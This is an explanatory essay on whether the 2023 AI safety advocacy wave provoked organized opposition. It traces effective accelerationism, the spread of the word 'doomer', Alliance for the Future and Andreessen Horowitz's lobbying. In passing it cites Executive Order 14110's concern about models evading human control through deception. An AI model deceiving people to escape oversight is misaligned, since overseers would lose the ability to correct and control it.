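# Did the 2023 surge in AI safety advocacy provoke an organized counter-mobilization?

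## The 2023 advocacy wave and how to recognize a counter-mobilization

AI safety advocacy is public or political effort to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, including the risk that people lose control of it. Until 2023 it was mostly confined to a small research community. In about eight months that year, advocates published two widely reported open letters, influenced part of a US presidential order and gave the British government the theme of an international summit. Over the next three years, opponents built their own movement, with lobbying operations and election funds, and helped defeat or undo several safety measures.

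Most of the opposition came after the advocacy and may have been provoked by it. But rules that cost companies money usually meet opposition, whoever proposes them and in whatever tone, and AI also became an enormous business in the years after 2023. A softer tone might have reduced the opposition if the advocates' manner provoked it, but would have made little difference if any serious rule would have met the same resistance.

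These disputes constantly involve frontier models and open-weight models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and training one costs so much that few companies try. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Some models are both. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. A law that holds developers responsible for what other people do with their models therefore places the greatest burden on those who publish weights.

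### A field that worked from the inside

Before 2023, the people who feared catastrophe from AI did little public campaigning. Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, described their approach as an "inside game" of taking safety research jobs at the leading AI companies, advising governments and writing for think tanks. Even after the 2023 letters, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, judged that most of the advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Street protest came later and stayed small. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, said turnout was low because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

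Much of the early money for AI safety came from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members ranked human extinction among the worst possible outcomes because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. The field therefore shared a set of funders and a philosophy that few voters had heard of. This was convenient while the work consisted of research grants and policy papers, but became a liability once opponents looked for something to attack.

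The Future of Life Institute was a partial exception to the quiet. Its founders in 2014 included physicist Max Tegmark and early Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, and Fortune (2023) counted it among the most vocal organizations calling for AI regulation.

### March to November 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March but became public a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) says that Bengio, Mila's founder and one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed on the day it became public. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), someone shared the embargoed text early and pranksters added false names. Institute staff wrote the letter with advice from Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits.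 The other signatories did not help draft it.

The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Its longer-term demands included new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm that AI causes. More than a thousand technologists and researchers signed initially, and the count later passed 31,000.

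The request was narrow in that only a handful of companies could train such a model, and the institute stressed that other research could continue and existing products could stay on sale. The letter's language, however, was sweeping. Signatories asked whether humanity should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and they wanted developers to show safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of a criminal trial. Someone who already distrusted regulators could easily read it as a plan to halt an industry by decree.

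Yet the first organized criticism came from researchers on bias, labor and other present harms. As Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023), these researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected damage the industry was already doing. Some traced this error to EA's philosophy. The critics wanted tighter control of AI companies, and Bristow and colleagues found that the two camps supported many of the same policies. The critics were angry about the manner of the advocacy, but they were not campaigning against regulation. Other critics could still reuse some of their charges, such as that the safety camp was elitist and had placed its own people in positions of influence.

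Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no law or pause. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message" (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). The purpose was to make the worry respectable. In the preamble, the organizers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, they hoped to bring such concerns "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming eccentric.

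More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader from Meta had signed. Meta was the large American company most inclined to publish its models' weights, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had long thought the fear of extinction was misplaced.

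The list of names fits poorly with a simple story of industry against safety. In the same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation, and Roose reported that he also supported government licenses for the makers of the largest models. So the industry was not united in the spring of 2023. Any account of the later opposition has to explain either why some companies changed their minds or why other companies and their investors came to have more influence than they did.

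President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. The order directed more than 50 federal bodies to carry out over 100 tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). It was revoked on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

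It is unclear how much the order owed to the two letters. Transformer counts it among the successes of the inside game, but an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023) and News 12 gives a more mixed picture of what moved the president. Biden's science council and his Cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, recalled that Biden was alarmed by fake images of himself and his dog, and by software that could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. Biden grew more worried after a weekend watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Most of this concerns fraud and fakery. The text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also suggests mixed influences. It builds on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a risk management framework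 and an order on racial equity, all older than the pause letter, and includes principles on workers, consumers and civil rights.

Order 14110 reflects the safety advocates' concerns most plainly in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a term close to "frontier model". The definition covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping novices make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. An opponent of the order might have objected to that part, to the civil rights part, or to Biden, so hostility to the order does not by itself count as hostility to warnings of extinction.

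The wave ended with the AI safety summit that British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a nonbinding declaration that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. Britain also set up an institute to test new models. It recruited from the leading laboratories, and Transformer noted that other governments copied it.

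All this attention produced very little law. Congress had barely begun to debate safeguards, and the only significant binding requirement was in Biden's order, which made some developers report on their largest models. If binding rules provoked the opposition, most of it should have appeared after 2023.

### What makes opposition a counter-mobilization

A counter-mobilization is organized opposition, with people, money and institutions, formed to resist another movement's goals, so critics alone do not amount to one. The standard account of how one arises comes from the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, who wrote in 1996 with the American abortion conflict much in mind. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) quotes a definition of a countermovement as a network of people and organizations that "share many of the same objects of concern" as the movement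 they oppose and compete with it for the attention of the state, the press and the public.

Meyer and Staggenborg gave three conditions for a countermovement to appear: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some group, and political allies are available to help the opponents organize. Simin Fadaee sets out these conditions in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014). Meyer and Staggenborg added that opposition is more likely to last when its leaders can present the dispute as part of a larger conflict of values.

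A movement can show signs of success without winning new laws. Fadaee mentions press coverage and a place on the parliamentary agenda, and notes that movements with no prospects seldom draw organized opposition. Nancy Whittier, whom she cites, calls the origins of countermovements "largely interpretive," meaning that opponents respond to how strong a movement looks. By that standard, the advocates of 2023 had met the first condition by November at the latest, since a summit of 28 governments can make a movement look powerful even if it binds nobody. The second condition was debatable at that point, because several of the companies with most to lose had signed the extinction statement. The third depended on politicians, most of whom had not yet taken sides.

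This theory does not easily settle who provoked whom. Its three conditions help predict when a countermovement will form, but they are compatible with almost any view of what its members are angry about. A winning movement threatens somebody's interests almost by definition. Scholars also disagree over what a countermovement has to oppose. In Fadaee's survey, some define it as resisting a social change and others as mobilizing against another movement. A company that lobbies against every AI bill, whoever wrote it, fits the first definition but perhaps not the second.

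Backlash therefore needs a narrower meaning than counter-mobilization. Here it means a hostile reaction that an advance or demand *causes*, as distinct from opposition that would have existed anyway. The political scientist Eric Patashnik uses the word more broadly. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of his book *Countermobilization*, he argues that sustained backlash requires motives, which come mostly from the costs a policy imposes, as well as the means to organize and opportunities to be heard. SoRelle objects that this includes a good deal of ordinary interest-group politics, and would rather reserve the term for groups that fear a loss of status. Her objection has force here, because a trade association that fights a costly bill is engaging in ordinary interest-group politics, while a technologist who organizes because other people have called his life's work a danger to humanity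 is closer to her idea of backlash.

### Four explanations

The explanation least flattering to the advocates is that they provoked the opposition. On this account, they talked of extinction, demanded a halt, and relied on insiders and a single philosophical movement, which made enemies that a more modest campaign would have avoided. If so, hostility should rise soon after the most alarming statements, and opponents should focus on the advocates' beliefs and funders even when a bill is mild. Comparable rules from other sponsors should meet less opposition.

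Another possibility is that any binding rule would have triggered the counter-mobilization. Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) attributes backlash to policies that impose losses or overreach. On this view, companies and investors could ignore open letters and summits, but organized once a legislature proposed duties with penalties attached. The term "overreach" somewhat blurs the line between a campaign's manner and its substance. A call for a moratorium is part of both, and someone who reacts to it may be reacting to either.

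Commercial stakes may matter more than both. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, and investment in AI then grew very fast. A rule that would have cost companies and investors little in 2021 could cost them a great deal by 2024. If these stakes drive opposition, the firms and funds most exposed to a rule should spend the most to stop it. Stable revenue also helps a campaign last. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights but that the side with more stable revenue kept growing longer. AI companies and their investors have such revenue. Safety advocates also had wealthy donors, so the imbalance was, at least initially, smaller than that between an industry and a typical citizens' group.

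Party politics could also explain the opposition. SoRelle reports that Patashnik collected episodes of backlash from *New York Times* articles for 1960 to 2019. He found that they became more common after the 1970s and attributed this partly to polarization, according to SoRelle. Republicans might have turned against AI safety rules chiefly because a Democratic president had issued some. In that case, opposition should rise and fall with elections and should not extend to measures that aren't associated with either party.

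These explanations can all be partly true. For example, the size of the commercial stakes largely determines how much a binding rule hurts. The importance of each cause depends on how much of the opposition would remain without it.

### Evidence that could separate them

Opposition that existed before the pause letter of March 2023 cannot have begun as a response to it. Effective accelerationism, an online movement for the fastest possible technical progress, dates from 2022, so the letter did not prompt its formation. Similarly, the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision of 1973 energized the antiabortion movement, but Staggenborg (2024) writes in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* that abortion opponents were already mobilizing against state reforms and the opening of New York's first freestanding clinic in 1970. An account that began in 1973 would overstate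 the effect of *Roe*, and an account of the AI case that began with the pause letter, or with the first bill that people remember, would make the same mistake.

The delay between advocacy and opposition is weak evidence of whether one provoked the other. Congress passed the Wilderness Act in 1964 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973, but the "Sagebrush Rebellion", a large protest by western ranchers and miners, came only between 1979 and 1983, according to Brulle and Aronczyk. Organized attacks on climate science began in 1989, a year after James Hansen's testimony to Congress. The lag of one or two years between the 2023 letters and the big lobbying campaigns is consistent with the letters provoking the campaigns, but also with companies waiting until there was a bill worth fighting.

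Opponents' stated reasons are the most direct evidence of their motives but also the easiest to fake, since activists choose arguments that attract supporters. After the Supreme Court's 1992 *Casey* ruling upheld *Roe* but allowed new restrictions, both sides of the abortion conflict quickly claimed to have lost. Staggenborg suggests they did so because threat mobilizes supporters. An investor who blames "doomers", a mostly pejorative name for people who think AI may well kill everyone, may be giving his true motive or merely picking the least popular target. His statement deserves more trust if he made it before he had a bill to defeat, or if making it harmed his interests.

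Lobbying records and campaign donations make private interests easier to document than beliefs, but a group with a private interest may still be sincere. Brulle and Aronczyk describe a climate countermovement in which energy companies worked alongside conservative foundations and nearly 100 think tanks, many of whose members saw climate policy as a threat to economic liberty. Party also mattered in the Sagebrush Rebellion, and Ronald Reagan made one of its leaders his Secretary of the Interior. The better test of motive is whether people with the same beliefs but no money at stake also organized, and whether companies with money at stake but different beliefs stayed out.

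The remaining evidence comes from comparison with fights that involved no warnings of human extinction. The western land laws still provoked a movement that grew from about 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on the harm done by pesticides, is a less clear comparison. The chemical industry responded with a large publicity campaign against her methods and findings, but Carson's warning was itself alarming, so it is unclear whether the industry was reacting to her tone or to the threat to its sales. Patashnik also studied policy changes that set off no backlash, including the savings and loan bailout, though that was hardly a new burden on a thriving industry.

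Bills about AI itself are a closer comparison. Legislators have proposed rules on hiring discrimination, fake images and chatbots that talk to children. These rules affect some of the same companies but don't stem from fear of extinction. If the same lobbies spend as much and fight as hard against them, the language of the pause letter is unlikely to have motivated the lobbying.

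## Effective accelerationism and the word "doomer"

The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), chose AI safety advocates as opponents well before the 2023 letters, so whatever provoked them must have come earlier.

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022. Few people knew until December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several users replied by asking what it was. He and another pseudonymous user then set out a doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), dated 10 July, four months before ChatGPT and eight before the pause letter.

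### What the founders were reacting to

The fullest account of the founders' motives comes from a Twitter audio discussion, which a listener roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). The transcript is dated 3 March 2023, less than four weeks before the pause letter became public. "Pmarca" is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

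Verdon recalled that the group bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and on people he called hall monitors, who wanted to control everyone else. They chose a name that parodied effective altruism (EA) because EA was popular and they wanted to troll it. Bayeslord worried more specifically that EA seemed to favor world government and that its supporters were gaining the means to pursue it. He had read *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers what it would take to survive if some future invention made mass destruction easy. Bostrom's answer involved far more preventive policing and global governance, which Bayeslord took as a recommendation for a "global panopticon". He also noticed that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor, was starting to put money into politics.

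Verdon and Andreessen had other motives that had little to do with AI safety. Verdon also described e/acc as a revolt by talented engineers against bureaucracy at big technology companies. He was unhappy that theoretical physics had made so little progress since the 1970s, and he had friends whose pessimism about the future had left them depressed. Andreessen complained about economic stagnation. He said he was an unironic accelerationist but wasn't sure he was a full e/acc.

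Hindsight may have sharpened these recollections, since by March 2023 Bankman-Fried's exchange had collapsed and ChatGPT was famous. But the 2022 text confirms part of the story. It contrasts e/acc with "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that could match people at most mental work) and closes with rebuttals to "AGI alarmists". Tech Policy Press describes Verdon's principles as mainly a rebuttal to EA's fear of AGI, which overstates it a little, since most of the text is about physics and markets. A supporter's essay, Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, finds in e/acc a strong dose of libertarianism and the old concerns of the extropian mailing lists, where futurists had been discussing space expansion and mind uploading. On that account, the beliefs already existed, and EA gave the people who held them an opponent.

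### Thermodynamics, markets and control

The doctrine starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", the idea that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer from this that the universe favors whatever captures free energy and converts it to entropy fastest. In their account, life does this well and does more of it by copying itself, and intelligence helps living things find more resources. They describe companies and states as larger organisms composed of many minds, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources toward the organizations that prove useful. E/acc proposes to speed up the whole process, which they call following the "will of the universe".

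That last step doesn't follow from the others. Physics may make an outcome likely without giving anyone a reason to want it. A reader commenting on the essay made this point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will feed other living things. The founders accepted some conclusions that most people would reject. They professed no particular loyalty to biological life and expected intelligence to leave it behind in order to spread to the stars.

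The case for markets is more serious and doesn't need the cosmology. It rests on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the capital in an economy belongs to firms that double in size each year and half to firms that don't grow. The average growth factor is 1.5. After a year the fast firms hold two thirds of the capital, and the average has risen to about 1.67, although no firm is growing any faster. If every firm had grown by a factor of 1.5, the average would have stayed at 1.5. The founders conclude that a society should let people try many things and distrust rules that make everyone do the same thing.

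They also argue that central control fails because regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system and never have full information, and because nothing below can correct the people at the top if they are corrupt or mistaken. Verdon's example in March 2023 was the pandemic, when China imposed one policy on everybody while American states tried different ones and could learn from the results. He also trusted rich individuals. In a podcast interview quoted in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023), he compared billionaires' power to a kind of vote, and contrasted their record of using capital well with politicians' skill at speaking on television.

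However, Fisher's theorem is about growth, so a firm that grows by pushing its costs onto others counts as fit. Selection also works by eliminating failures, which is a good way to learn only if somebody survives each failure. AI safety advocates think that one sufficiently bad mistake with a very capable system could be final. Verdon conceded that more variance means "more potential for downside", but he expected the upside to outweigh it. The 2022 text argues that intelligent machines without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones. That might reassure someone who cares about the future of consciousness, but it doesn't address whether humans would survive.

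This argument depends little on how anybody campaigned. Someone who believed it would oppose a licensing scheme for AI in 2022 or in 2032, whoever proposed it.

### How "doomer" widened

The word "doomer" predates the AI debate. In the 2000s, users of online peak oil forums applied it to people who expected industrial society to collapse as oil ran short, and some called themselves doomers. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a depressed young man who had given up on the future. In both uses, a doomer expected the worst and saw little point in trying to prevent it.

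Speakers in the March 2023 discussion used the word in both this sense and a newer one. Verdon described his own former state of mind as a "doomer rabbit hole" that physicists can fall into when they think too hard about the eventual heat death of the universe. But the speakers also talked about "AI doomer people" as a faction. They said friends had become "doomerpilled" by reading the forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. They also used "decel", short for decelerationist. Applying "doomer" to AI safety campaigners changed its meaning, since people who campaign for safety rules generally believe that the rules could help.

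The speakers suspected doomers of being dangerous as well as pessimistic. Andreessen asked what might make the dispute violent and recalled that he had stopped opening physical mail because of the bombing campaign by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He reasoned that somebody who truly believed the world was ending would do anything. Bayeslord disavowed violence on e/acc's behalf, and Verdon said that e/acc supporters and doomers got along at parties.

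By 2024 the word was being applied to policies as well as people. While California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World quoted at length from an article in the online magazine Pirate Wires. According to the article, "doomers" had led almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared, and the reporting thresholds in Biden's executive order, which were based on computing power, were a mark of "doomer thought". Those thresholds only determined who had to report to the government. They didn't forbid anyone to train or release a model, and a person could support them without thinking extinction at all likely.

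The article's claim about where the thresholds came from had some merit, because groups with EA funding had been early and active in the field. But a reader who saw the word "doomer" only in this context would conclude that a disclosure rule belonged to a doomsday movement.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 31 January 2025) defines doomers as people who fear that superhuman AI will exterminate humanity, as distinct from people concerned about misinformation, biased algorithms or lost jobs. But the essay applies the term more broadly than it defines it. Its list of "AI Doomer lobbyists and activists" includes PauseAI, which wants development to stop, as well as policy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Later that year David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, attacked a "Doomer Industrial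 Complex".

Landau-Taylor writes that opponents coined the word "doomer" and that many of the people it describes find it somewhat offensive, though some have adopted it for lack of a better name. He apologizes for the rudeness but uses it anyway. The group lacks a better name partly because other people began using its earlier ones. It first called its subject "AI safety" and then "AI alignment", but people with lesser worries took up both phrases. Yudkowsky proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody else could plausibly adopt, but few of his allies wanted to use it.

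The history of the word "doomer" fits two explanations equally well: the advocates' manner provoked the opposition, or opponents of reporting rules were merely picking the least popular target. The timing slightly favors the second, because people applied the word to disclosure rules only once there were such rules to fight. But the founders of e/acc were already using it with evident feeling in March 2023, when they had no bill to defeat.

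### From a pseudonym to a lobbying group

For its first year, e/acc was mostly a joke among late-night Twitter users. Bayeslord remembered early conversations with five or ten listeners at three in the morning. In 2023 the movement gained powerful supporters. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their profiles on X (formerly Twitter), and in October Andreessen published a manifesto in a similar spirit. In November OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days. The dispute brought the phrase "effective accelerationism" toward the mainstream, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. The board said Altman had not been candid with it, but in 2025 Landau-Taylor was still describing the episode as a failed coup by AI doomers. By December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was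 warning an audience at a defense forum against the movement's attitude.

That same month *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon, with a voice analysis as supporting evidence. Verdon had left Google and founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Mollman reports that he gave interviews under his own name after the article. His identification also showed that the most prominent e/acc had a business interest in the outcome of the debate. In the March discussion he had said it would be a "very dark future" if Nvidia sold AI chips only to approved organizations, and that he wanted to build computers from entirely different materials, outside the existing supply chain. His company's product was therefore also his answer to regulation. It is hard to tell whether the belief or the business came first, and the distinction may not matter much to Verdon, because he thinks markets express the will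 of the universe.

In early 2024, Verdon joined the board of Alliance for the Future, a new lobbying group in Washington. Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who wrote a newsletter on AI, founded and directed it. The group's *About Us* page lists Perry Metzger, who was running his own AI startup, as chairman and Jon Askonas, a politics professor, as the third board member. Chau kept some distance from e/acc's philosophy, telling an interviewer that e/acc had positions on the meaning of life, while his organization was practical.

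Its launch manifesto is far more conventional than the 2022 text. It drops the thermodynamics, and a free-market think tank could have endorsed most of it. The group promised to resist an "escalating panic" about AI and wanted the law to punish fraud or identity theft committed with AI without regulating the technology itself. It opposed new agencies and licensing schemes, arguing that established companies use them to shut out competitors. It also argued that open models make security flaws easier to find and let engineers without rich employers take part. The group appealed to free speech and military strength, and assured conservatives that AI would take over paperwork no one enjoys.

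The group complained in its manifesto of opponents with "billions of dollars in backing", but seems to have had very little money itself. The manifesto named no donors, gave no budget and ended with an appeal to readers for money. The group registered as a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby extensively and need not publish its donors' names, so outsiders can't easily tell who responded. By March 2026 its website listed the three board members, one scholar and one senior fellow. It also listed Chau as a former executive director, but no successor.

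Alliance for the Future's first large campaign was against SB 1047. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* found racist and sexist posts by Chau and false claims in the campaign's material, including that the bill would create a regulator with "police powers". The group continued after Chau left. Its *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* explains why it joined Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy organization, in asking Congress to temporarily override some state AI laws. The group, which had Verdon on its board, feared that the states' AI rules would conflict, though three years earlier Verdon had praised the states for trying different policies and learning which worked.

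Alliance for the Future meets the definition of a counter-mobilization, though a small one, because it has a board, a legal form and a campaign. Its founders came from e/acc and from Washington policy circles, and at least two of its three directors had AI companies.

### Did safety proposals cause it?

People who know both camps disagree about how much safety advocates provoked this opposition. The AI researcher Richard Ngo believes that they provoke opposition in general by appearing to seek power. In an online exchange in mid-2024, he said that e/acc had come together partly to defend open-source AI against them. (In these debates "open source" usually covers open-weight models.) He granted that the anonymous posters would have existed anyway, but thought the safety side's hostility to open source was perhaps the biggest single reason they became an organized political force, since movements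 grow faster when they have an enemy. He pointed to e/acc flags that adapted the old "come and take it" slogan to computer chips, and to libertarians who didn't care for internet jokes but had moved toward e/acc because they too opposed SB 1047. He added that people in Silicon Valley had resented the Democrats for a decade before organizing against them, so a grievance alone was not enough to create a political movement.

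Others in the exchange saw no such causal link. They replied that e/acc exists to speed up technology, so it would have fought any proposal to slow AI down, and that it supported open source only as a means to that end. One doubted that tact would have helped, because anything short of a promise that open models would be fine forever would have had much the same effect, perhaps a little later. A small community also could not control what everyone said. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who did not speak for that community, had likened open models to giving everyone nuclear weapons. Ngo admitted that he had no clear evidence beyond his impressions from knowing people on both sides.

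The founding text of e/acc, from July 2022, never mentions open source, so the movement did not begin as a defense of it. The subject was prominent by March 2023 because the weights of Meta's Llama model had just leaked onto a file-sharing network, which delighted the speakers and had little to do with safety campaigners. Much of the speakers' irritation was with OpenAI and other companies that kept models on their own servers, although Andreessen blamed that caution on the companies' worries about existential risk.

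The same discussion suggests that safety advocates had some part in it. When one speaker asked about regulating AI chips, bayeslord answered that people had floated this along with licenses for training models, and he called it a massive risk. So the grievance on the flags dates to March 2023 or earlier, and it was a reaction to policy ideas from the safety side. The pause letter and the extinction statement did not yet exist, so it cannot have been a reaction to them.

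Ngo's argument fits the events of 2024 better. Alliance for the Future appeared after Biden's order and within weeks of SB 1047's introduction in February. Its manifesto had a section on why open source is vital, and Chau said he would strongly oppose anything that stopped people from publishing model weights. In this case an organization did form around concrete proposals. But one would expect the same if binding rules cause opposition regardless of tone, and the group objected in its manifesto to licensing and new agencies at least as strongly as to the treatment of open models. A proposal that exempted open models might have lost the group some allies, but its board would still have objected.

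Safety advocates probably contributed to e/acc's origin, but earlier and less avoidably than critics of the 2023 campaign think. The founders were reacting to a philosophy, the money behind it, and what they imagined its followers would do with power, at a time when those followers were hardly campaigning in public. A gentler pause letter would not have changed that. It might have left e/acc with a smaller audience, but ChatGPT and the fight at OpenAI were also drawing people in, and nobody can say how many would have come without the letter.

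## Andreessen Horowitz and the growth of AI industry lobbying

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had enthusiastic followers but very little money. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, had plenty of money and was investing heavily in AI, cryptocurrency and biotechnology. One of its founders, Marc Andreessen, had talked with the founders of e/acc in the audio discussion of March 2023. That June, he published an essay about AI, aimed largely at people who fear it. In July 2024, he and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump for president. By then, taxes and cryptocurrency mattered at least as much as AI.

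### From an essay to an endorsement

On 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, a16z published Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*. He said he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Of the firm's statements, this one most directly supports the idea that safety advocates provoked it. Andreessen had no bill to defeat yet and was complaining about other people's alarm, but he also worried that the alarm had reached Washington, where Sam Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation three weeks earlier.

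Andreessen discussed five fears and rejected the first four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with hateful or false output, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He argued that AI cannot decide to kill people because it is not alive and evolution never gave it a will to survive, so it is no more likely to turn on its owners than a toaster. This misses the concern of most of the worried researchers, who fear systems that people train to pursue goals. A chess program pursues its goal very well without being alive. His demand for a testable hypothesis was fairer. He asked how anyone would know a danger zone was near, and complained that advocates mostly didn't answer.

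Andreessen was harsher about the believers. He compared them to an apocalyptic cult, described professional safety researchers as "paid to be doomers", and accused some of wanting airstrikes on data centers. The last accusation had some basis, since Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that March that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban. But Andreessen also wrote at length about a different enemy, the "thought police" who would make chatbots censor speech. This grievance was much older than the pause letter, and he said he had watched the same thing happen in a decade of fights over social media.

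Andreessen accepted the fifth fear but thought existing criminal law and AI-assisted defense could deal with it. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win. By July he was taking this argument to Washington, where he found that AI policy discussions changed once someone mentioned China, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations* (2023).

Andreessen (2023) widened the attack in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, two weeks before Biden's executive order. He wrote that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology that went by a dozen names, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability, social responsibility and tech ethics. He dated the campaign back six decades, before anyone was lobbying about AI. His most detailed example was nuclear power, whose decline he blamed on the precautionary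 principle, the idea that a new technology should be proven safe before people use it widely. On AI he went further than in June, arguing that any slowdown would lead to deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". The first two names on his list of "patron saints" were the Twitter accounts of the e/acc founders.

Andreessen insisted that his manifesto was not a political philosophy, but Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Two months later, on 14 December, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would support candidates who favored an "optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose those who did not, whatever their party. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023) reported this as the firm's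 first such spending. Tech Policy Press was less sure that anything had changed, since Andreessen had been giving to politicians for years. The sums did change later. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $25 million from each founder to a single AI election fund, Leading the Future.

Horowitz's announcement did not mention extinction or doomers, and it did not comment on safety advocates' tone. It gave AI about as much space as cryptocurrency and biology. But he objected specifically to "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are arithmetic operations, and Biden's executive order, issued six weeks earlier, used them to set its reporting thresholds. Horowitz was therefore objecting to a rule that safety advocates had influenced.

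The next text came on 5 July 2024. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, use "Little Tech" to mean startups, as opposed to the large incumbents of Big Tech. They listed six ways in which the government had become hostile to startups:

- Regulators had tried to cripple the blockchain industry with investigations and threats.
- They were getting permission to do the same to AI.
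- They were pressing banks to drop startups they disliked.
- They were preventing large companies from buying startups.
- Defense and intelligence agencies favored big suppliers.
- The administration wanted to tax unrealized capital gains.

One of the six lines is about AI, and the founders present AI's situation as a repeat of what had already happened to cryptocurrency. They don't mention AI safety or SB 1047, the California bill their firm was campaigning against that summer.

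### Taxes, cryptocurrency and access

Eleven days later, the founders released a 90-minute podcast explaining why they were endorsing Trump. Their three main reasons were taxes, AI and cryptocurrency, according to Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. Andreessen called the tax proposal "sort of the final straw", "on top of everything else". A source told Fortune (2024) that the two men would donate personally, not through the firm.

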